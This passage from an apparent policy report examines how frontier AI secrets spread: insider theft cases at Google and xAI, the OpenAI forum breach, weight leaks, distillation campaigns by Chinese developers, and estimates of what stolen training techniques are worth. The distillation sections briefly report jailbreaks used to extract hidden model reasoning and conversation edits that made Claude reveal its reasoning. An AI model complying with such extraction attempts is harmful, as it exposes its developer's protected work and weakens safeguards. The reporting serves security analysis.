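Ding was an insider who already had access, so he belongs in RAND's third class of attacker. The third insight level restricts copying text and moving labelled files, which is almost exactly what he did. The fourth level compares door logs with travel records, which might have exposed the badge trick, but only after he had taken the files.

Limiting access might have mattered more. Ding's lawyers said that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. The defence had reason to stress that number, but if it is roughly right and one in 10,000 of those people were willing to steal, about 16 potential thieves would have had access.

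The trial did not settle whether anyone gained capability from the documents. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The jury could convict him of theft without deciding whether his company had built anything.

### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from two anonymous sources in a *New York Times* report, published in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

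OpenAI executives told employees and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, and the public learned of it only in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government.

The hacker got into the kind of staff chat that worried the experts in RAND's insight study, and took information about how OpenAI designs its models. An auditor who checked only whether an attacker had come near the weights would have concluded that OpenAI's defences had worked.

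The measures that apply here are stronger login checks, monitoring for intruders, and fewer sensitive details in shared forums, all of which are cheap and come from the first two insight levels. It is impossible to judge how much this loss mattered, because nobody has said publicly which designs the forum posts described or in how much detail. A general conversation about a new architecture might have been of little use to a rival, but a list of settings that had worked in a large training run could have saved it many experiments.

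### xAI's lawsuits over departing staff

Eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all for OpenAI. Two lawsuits followed, one against an engineer and the other against OpenAI.

The engineer, Xuechen Li, was one of xAI's first 20 or so and had access to components across all of its technology, according to PPC Land. xAI alleges that he uploaded proprietary data to his own storage on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that the complaint also says he sold about $7 million of company stock shortly before leaving and later admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, and no court is known to have ruled on whether xAI's account is true.

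In September 2025, a judge issued a temporary restraining order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information. OpenAI withdrew his job offer.

xAI's suit against OpenAI, also from September 2025, accused it of arranging the departures to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did, but nothing that OpenAI did. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) goes through the allegations:

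- Li uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account.
- Another employee copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting about product plans and contracts.
- Two kept work chats on their own devices after leaving and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party.
- One tried to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI, and failed.
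- Two moved to OpenAI without, as far as xAI alleged, taking anything.

These departures have little in common except the destination. Copying a whole codebase would be theft, if xAI can prove it happened. Two people changed jobs without taking anything, which is ordinary and lawful, though they still knew what they had learned at xAI.

xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques that Li understood, and wanted to know what had gone into Grok 4, xAI's newest model. Lin dismissed this version for good in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking job candidates about past work is routine, so a court can't infer from it that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential.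 OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

The interview allegation is weak evidence against OpenAI, but it describes a plausible way for insights to spread. A candidate trying to impress an interviewer may describe the method behind their previous employer's latest model, even if the interviewer doesn't ask about it.

Li's alleged upload is better suited to technical controls, such as the third insight level's limits on moving labelled files and keeping complete copies of sensitive code. Ordinary access control would have helped less, because Li reportedly worked across all of xAI's technology. A young company with a few dozen engineers can hardly divide knowledge among its staff as a large one can.

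### Leaks of model weights

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta couldn't take them back, and within weeks hobbyists were running compressed versions on ordinary laptops.

In January 2024, a user posted an unidentified model online, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden marker that can help a company trace a leak.

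Neither leaker had to get past the defences that RAND recommends for weights, because each company had sent the file out itself. A bandwidth cap does not stop a transfer that the company approves. Central control of every copy, which RAND introduces at its third security level for weights, might have led Meta and Mistral to offer access through their own servers, but Meta wanted researchers to have the weights and examine them. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how well a developer can guard weights that never leave its buildings.

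Anyone who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights had the same model as Meta's approved researchers, but learned nothing about training the next version beyond what Meta had explained in its paper.

### What the law can and can't stop

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue someone who acquires, discloses or uses such information by improper means. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against Ding.

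The requirement for reasonable measures gives companies a legal reason to take insight security seriously. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because 160,000 people had access and the labels were inconsistent, but the jury convicted him. Limiting access and labeling documents properly, as RAND recommends at the second and third insight levels, would still leave a defendant with fewer arguments.

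Courts can act quickly when someone has taken files. xAI sued Li on August 28, 2025, and obtained a restraining order within a week. That speed helps only if the company notices the loss, and deleting the files doesn't erase what the person who took them remembers. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* and related commentary, both from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explain that the order also left xAI with no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used what Li allegedly took, because he never started work there.

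#### People who change jobs

The law protects companies much less when a departing employee takes only what they remember, especially in California, where Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Suppose a researcher spends two years improving one company's training recipe and then takes the same job at a rival. Many states would let the first company enforce a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for competitors for some period, but California wouldn't, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business.

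In some states, the company could also argue that the researcher will inevitably use its secrets in a job so similar. California courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete clause. Beck Reed Riden traces the rule to a 2002 case, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, and adds that merely possessing a trade secret isn't misappropriation. The company has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

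A non-disclosure agreement still forbids the researcher from handing over confidential documents or explaining the recipe to new colleagues, and it gives the old employer a clear case if either happens. But the researcher will remember which experiments failed. When the new team chooses between two approaches, the researcher will naturally favour the one that seemed to work before, and nobody could easily separate a remembered secret from good professional judgement. The former employer also has to discover a breach before it can enforce the agreement. Ding's employment agreement and Google's code of conduct both prohibited what he did, according to the US Department of Justice, and he signed them years before he started copying.

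These limits affect some proposals for stricter security, such as the draft standard for level 5, which would have custodians of weights accept restrictions after they leave a company. In California, those restrictions could probably require them to keep information confidential and return equipment, but not bar them from joining a competitor. A developer there that wants to keep departing staff from taking a technique with them mostly has to limit how many people know it, or give those who do good reasons to stay.

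There is a case for leaving the law as it is. Lin feared that a looser rule would expose employers to lawsuits whenever they asked about a candidate's past work or hired someone who had improperly kept old files. Freedom to change jobs also lets staff leave a company whose conduct they think is dangerous.

Enforcement abroad is harder still. American prosecutors could arrest Ding because he lived in California. The government's sanctions cut the Chinese companies off from American investors, but sanctions can't make anyone return or delete a document. It is also doubtful that Ding's sentence will deter others. Less than a year in prison may frighten a well-paid engineer, but it would matter little to a state that had recruited one.

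### Undetected thefts and unproved gains

The public record includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. Google's software missed Ding's uploads for nearly a year, and he might have resigned quietly if he hadn't promoted his startup in public. OpenAI's staff knew about the forum break-in for about 15 months before outsiders did. A researcher who memorizes a method leaves no files for an investigator to find, and a competent intelligence service would also try to leave no evidence.

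We therefore can't tell from the number of cases whether secrets leak more often than weights. The two weight leaks became famous because the leakers posted the files where anyone could find them. A thief who kept stolen weights on private servers might be nearly as hard to detect from outside as one who stole an algorithmic secret. The cases are better evidence of how information gets out. They show that an ordinary employee could take thousands of pages from one of the world's largest technology companies using a notes app, and that a hacker could learn about model designs without reaching the models.

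The legal outcomes are also a reason for caution about accusations. The judge rejected half of the counts against Ding, although a jury had unanimously found him guilty on them. xAI's case against OpenAI ended before any evidence about OpenAI's internal work came out, so Lin ruled only that the allegations were inadequate and did not decide whether anything had leaked.

Even a proven theft may reveal little about capability. In ordinary disputes, a court can look for copied features or a product that appeared too quickly. Beck Reed Riden cites WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former chief executive founded a rival. The rival demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the court accepted this as evidence that the rival had used stolen code.

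That reasoning is hard to apply to a frontier model. Its developers can't fully explain how particular training choices produced particular abilities, and a stolen technique may leave no trace in the finished weights. An accuser would need the rival's code, experiment logs and internal messages, which a court normally makes available only after the accuser has presented a plausible case. Frontier developers also release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement isn't suspicious in itself. It could equally have come from a stolen document, a published paper or the company's own experiments.

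## How techniques spread through publication, rediscovery and distillation

Most AI techniques reach other developers without theft. Companies publish some of them, and rivals work out others from what a product can do. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train on its answers. Reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, are the best example because a second company matched the first within about four months.

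### What developers publish

Leading American developers used to publish much of their best work. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, architecture and mix of training data. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, hardware, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind stayed more open for longer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had tightened its review of papers and would delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Closed models now stay ahead of open ones for about that long, so rivals may already have found a technique by the time such a paper appears.

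Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, tell outsiders more than closed developers do. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba usually publish a technical report that explains the architecture and the main training steps. Few developers also release their data and full training code, as the Olmo 3 team did. Closed developers can read these reports without having to publish anything in return.

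### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The insight behind reasoning models is among the most valuable of recent years. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on an index that combines many capability tests has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, but its announcement disclosed the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful kind more likely. Charts in the announcement showed results improving with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer. Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked and that more computing power would improve the results, but not which problems OpenAI had trained on, how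 it had scored the answers or what had failed.

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek then released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 roughly matched the full version of o1 on competition mathematics.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 disclosed much of what OpenAI had withheld. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the right format. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 were right and earned 1 point each, a right answer would score about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training made the high-scoring answers more likely. R1-Zero's success rate on a mathematics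 competition rose from 16% to 71%.

The rest of the paper explains how DeepSeek added a few thousand examples to make the reasoning readable, and describes two approaches that failed. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, but within days a Berkeley group reported reproducing the basic effect on a number puzzle, with a small model and about $30 of computing power.

#### Where DeepSeek got the technique

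DeepSeek developed part of the technique itself. It published its scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. But it released no reasoning model of this kind until after o1, so independent discovery can't be the whole explanation.

Other labs probably learned what to try from OpenAI's product and announcement, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the basic concept easy to reverse-engineer. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot also published a reasoning model trained in a similar way, as we would expect if several capable teams had seen the same demonstration and started work at about the same time.

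The third explanation is that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI accused it of using jailbreaks to obtain o1's hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained some. Copying could have helped with R1's training examples or its base model, but it can't easily account for R1-Zero's improvement during reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero learned from its own attempts.

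The US government's evidence doesn't settle how DeepSeek built the first R1. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of distilling twelve American models to train its R1 and V3 models. Eight of the twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the first R1, and the list does not include o1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the data may have gone into later versions.

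The best-supported account is that DeepSeek combined its own earlier work with what OpenAI had shown publicly. Copying outputs from OpenAI's models may have contributed, but nobody has published evidence that R1 depended on it.

### How distillation works

In distillation, one developer uses a stronger model (the teacher) to train its own model (the student):

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as writing software, and prepares many prompts that call for it.
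2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher reveals.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer, one token at a time.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

In the fourth step, training minimizes −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ), where *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the student gives to the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer.

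This is cruder than the process researchers first called distillation in 2015, in which the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. If a teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 35%, a customer normally sees only the word the teacher picked, not the probabilities. Interconnects therefore considers today's practice a form of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written.

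#### What the student gains

Distillation can work very well for a specific skill. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models. One with 32 billion weights scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning instead. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team got strong results from just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, probably because the student model already had most of the necessary knowledge.

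A student model can also outperform its teacher. In Interconnects' view, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints.

Distillation doesn't give the student model's developer the teacher model's weights, architecture or training system, and the developer can copy only the abilities it thinks to ask about. Training on a strong teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers can't always predict.

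Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder to copy because a student model has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts uses most of the computing power, and that another model's answers can't replace them. A teacher model can still help by writing the problems or grading the attempts. Distillation therefore supplements a developer's own reinforcement learning research, since the developer still has to know how to run the training.

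Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as those that stop people from using it to develop biological weapons. The developer of a distilled model could add its own safeguards, but distillation doesn't require it to.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another limit of distillation, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than the leading American models, one of which Moonshot allegedly distilled. The evidence is thin because CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated K3's cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. A company that had put less effort into cyber training would also produce a similar model.

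### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Later that month, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, partly by tracing account data to particular staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

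Interconnects, whose author worked on Olmo 3, tried to estimate how useful this data was. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion. That much data could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models, while DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect. But token counts are a crude measure, as the Stanford result with 1,000 questions shows.

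On April 23, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded that models copied this way lack the originals' full capabilities.

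In September, the joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI went further, accusing six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and calling distillation the "critical core" of their work. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much of their models' ability came from it. Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial even to the later stages of their training.

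China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral method that American developers also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models, but objects to fake accounts, broken terms of service and competitors' use of its work. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. Drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, it finds that Chinese organizations are using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

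### Protecting outputs

Storing a model's weights more securely does not protect the answers the company sells. RAND's third security level for weights limits queries, but only for each set of credentials. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary software developer could reach without attracting attention. So a company has to recognize that thousands of accounts are working together, and few of the other measures in the weight security levels help with that.

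Anthropic now returns Claude's reasoning to outside developers only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some users had made Claude print the reasoning anyway by altering earlier parts of a conversation. On several recent models, accounts created since August 31, 2026, can no longer make such changes without losing the reasoning. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this rule covers all developer accounts. Some honest customers edit conversations for good reasons and must now adapt their software.

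The three US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. A company doing this would need to be confident in its suspicions, because a wrongly flagged customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

Government action has been slower. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would require the government to publish a list of companies responsible for distillation campaigns and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation.

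There is some evidence that the companies' own defences work. The Chinese developer Z.AI missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a single anonymous account, and new American limits on computing power may delay the model further. In the same month, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said it performed as well as models three or four times its size.

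### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The time between a closed model's release and the first open model that matches it gives a rough idea of how fast capability spreads. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cyber ability, and CAISI has tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those that anyone can download from those with private questions.

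| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
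| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |

The best estimate is therefore four to eight months, with the lower figure more likely on familiar tests. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, which would explain why open models do worse on private ones. Interconnects similarly argues that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

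It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI put the gap in cyber ability at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it has since narrowed, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). But Epoch AI's overall estimate rose slightly over a similar period, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

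These figures count from a model's release, which may come months after the company built it. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. A company's lead in internal capabilities is therefore longer than the table suggests.

The estimates also don't measure how long a secret lasts, because a developer may lag for lack of chips even if it knows every technique. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Such companies are only months behind, which suggests that techniques and outputs reach them quickly, but they also developed some of their techniques themselves.

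### When a secret is still worth keeping

Guarding techniques might seem pointless if they spread this fast. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance, and others identify it, reverse-engineer it and catch up. It concludes that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the only question is how long secrets last.

How long a technique takes to spread still matters a great deal. AISI regards open models' lag in cyber ability as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. A few extra months would be valuable to defenders even if the technique eventually became common knowledge.

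Secrets also seem to spread faster than they do when judged by the record of known techniques, because outsiders can count only the ones that got out. If a company has used an unusual method of preparing data for three years and nobody else has thought of it, it won't appear in any history of the field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

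Protecting a technique gains a company the time between the likely date of a theft and the date when rivals would have got the technique anyway. Suppose a spy could take a technique next month. If rivals would rediscover it in three months, perfect security gains two months. If rivals can't see the technique in use and would take two years to find it, security gains 23 months. If the company is about to release a product that makes the idea obvious, security gains almost nothing for the idea itself.

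The details of a technique may still be worth protecting after a release. OpenAI's announcement revealed the idea behind o1, but a rival with the full training recipe could have skipped much of the work DeepSeek did between September and January. A company can also protect an idea by keeping the product internal, but it gives up the revenue from selling it.

The value of a secret is hard to judge in advance because a company rarely knows what its rivals are about to discover. But it can review its restrictions when something changes. After DeepSeek published its recipe for training reasoning models, for example, other companies had little reason to keep the same basic method from their own staff and could focus on protecting whatever they did differently.

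## How much capability training techniques and data are worth

Published estimates imply that a year's progress in a leading developer's training techniques would let a rival get the same results with a tenth to half of the computing power. A few breakthroughs account for much of that gain, so the average is a poor guide to the value of any particular secret. Better data may have contributed as much as better algorithms, and some of the most expensive data is private.

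### The eight-month estimate

Researchers usually measure a technique by how much computing power it saves. If a new training method matches an older one's result with a quarter of the computing operations, it is four times as efficient.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this measure to the whole field. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula for the prediction error *L*:

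*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The error falls as either grows. Ho and colleagues estimated the other values from their data. To represent better methods, they let each weight and each token count for more every year, at rates they also estimated.

Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the rates of improvement for weights and tokens add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better methods made each weight twice as useful every 24 months and each token twice as useful every 12. The computing power needed for a given result would then halve every eight months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

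They also found that the efficiency of methods doubled roughly every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times each year, or around 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. The computing power that developers used grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it contributed more to progress than better methods did.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, or gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, because nobody trained very large models with 2014 methods. The data also doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, and it covers only pretraining.

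A deeper problem is that the formula treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. If the companies with the most chips also had the best methods, the formula could credit some of the effect of one to the other. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts this criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill and says the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

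### Newer estimates

Ho's review for Epoch AI compares several more recent studies, whose central estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. His own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. That guess is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, where progress has recently been fast but public data is scarce.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead studied the cost of running a model. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better techniques, they used only open-weight models, whose profit margins competition keeps low, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this paper for a threefold annual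 gain in effective compute, but it is about the cost of using models, not training them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, including one based on running costs, to get a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. The paper examines whether automated AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people, and finds that uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer. Outsiders can do little to narrow this range, because frontier companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model.

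### What a stolen year is worth

These rates give a rough estimate of how much secrets are worth. If methods become *r* times as efficient each year, a thief who gets *t* years of techniques can reach the same result with *r*^*t* times less computing power. The table includes an estimate of pretraining progress from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), based on experiments on individual innovations.

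| Source of the rate | One year of secrets | Six months | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, pretraining | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.08 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, running costs | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.10 |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 | 3.2 | 1.21 |

Suppose a rival would need $100 million of computing power to match a model with its own methods. At the eight-month rate, a year of the leader's secrets would cut that to $35 million, six months of secrets to about $59 million, and one month to $92 million. If the rival spent the full $100 million anyway, a year of secrets would be like having 2.8 times as many chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a 2.8-fold gain equals nearly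 eight months of that growth.

The $8 million figure, which seems small, is for only one month of secrets, the unit that Dean's forecast uses for its security scale. A spy who stays in place can take another month's findings every month, and the rival would then share in all of the leader's progress.

The saving on one training run also doesn't count the research needed to develop the techniques. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If so, developing techniques that double efficiency takes about as much research as had been done before. This estimate is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.7 times.

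The calculation assumes that the rival knows none of the secrets. If the rival had already gained a factor of 1.7 by working out some of them itself, stealing the whole year's techniques would bring only another factor of 1.7. Since techniques spread quickly, most theft from a leading developer would probably bring less than the table shows.

### Why an average misprices a breakthrough

Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that progress is very uneven, which an average rate hides. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, to see how much computing power each innovation saved. Most cut the computing power needed by a factor of less than 1.5. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement when the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. A thief who collects many small innovations should therefore expect a smaller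 combined gain than the individual results imply.

The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM, an earlier architecture, needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the computing budgets of 2023, the transformer would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 352.

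The other big gain came from a better rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training text. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows. Developers who had followed the earlier advice were making models too big and training them on too little text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023, although nobody knows how many developers had followed the earlier advice.

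The transformer and the new rule account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the paper could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally. The rule fits in one sentence, yet at the eight-month rate it was worth about 15 months of average progress. At the paper's own slower rate of 2.1-fold a year, the transformer was worth nearly eight years.

These figures are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million weights. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth only a 7.2-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress. Both studies found that one idea was worth years, so that general finding is more trustworthy than the 88% figure.

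Reasoning models are a more recent example. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early ones improved results on some tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, which is over two years of progress at the eight-month rate. These models also cost more to run. DeepSeek had a comparable model about four months after OpenAI's first, so the technique was worth a lot as a secret, but only for a short time.

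A company that protected every secret according to the average value would therefore protect most of them too much and a few far too little. It may not know which are which, because an idea's effect can change with scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that innovations that depend on large amounts of computing power did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. Conversely, a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI.

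Finding out which training ideas work takes expensive experiments, so the results may be worth more to a thief than the ideas themselves. A rival might have read about every technique a leading developer uses and still avoid many of those experiments by learning which techniques the developer kept.

Serious developers already have much of the historical gain, however, because they all use transformers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against them there is no annual gain. Unless the leader has found something on the scale of the transformer, a year of its secrets could be worth much less to a close competitor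 than the historical averages imply.

### What a thief gets from weights and from a recipe

| | Weights | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | One finished model | A way to build similar models and improve later ones |
| When it is useful | Almost at once | After months of preparation and training |
| What the thief must add | Chips to run the model | A large cluster of chips, data and experienced engineers |
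| What reduces its value | Newer models | Publication, rediscovery and newer techniques |

Suppose a company is a year behind the leader and both improve at the same pace. If it steals the leader's weights, it has a model a year ahead of its own. Twelve months later, its own research has produced a model just as good, so the stolen one no longer helps it compete. If the company steals the leader's techniques instead, it has to wait while it trains a model with them. But its later research starts from a better position, so for years it could be further ahead than it would have been without the theft. That advantage would shrink if much of the company's progress had come from copying the leader, because it would have less left to copy.

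Stolen weights can also help a thief build later models. The thief can train other models on the stolen model's answers without any limit on queries, and can see the probability of every possible next token, which customers normally can't. Weights for a model that is good at research could also help the thief's own staff find new techniques.

#### The need for chips

News from China gives some idea of how much a recipe depends on chips. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access completely, it expects the six months between its major models to grow to a year or more, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the restrictions on chips and on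 the outputs of American models as a serious threat to Chinese developers.

Moonshot already knows how to train a competitive model and publishes much of its method, so a better training recipe alone would not remove this obstacle. The forecast comes from anonymous sources, and even if it is right, Moonshot would slow down rather than stop.

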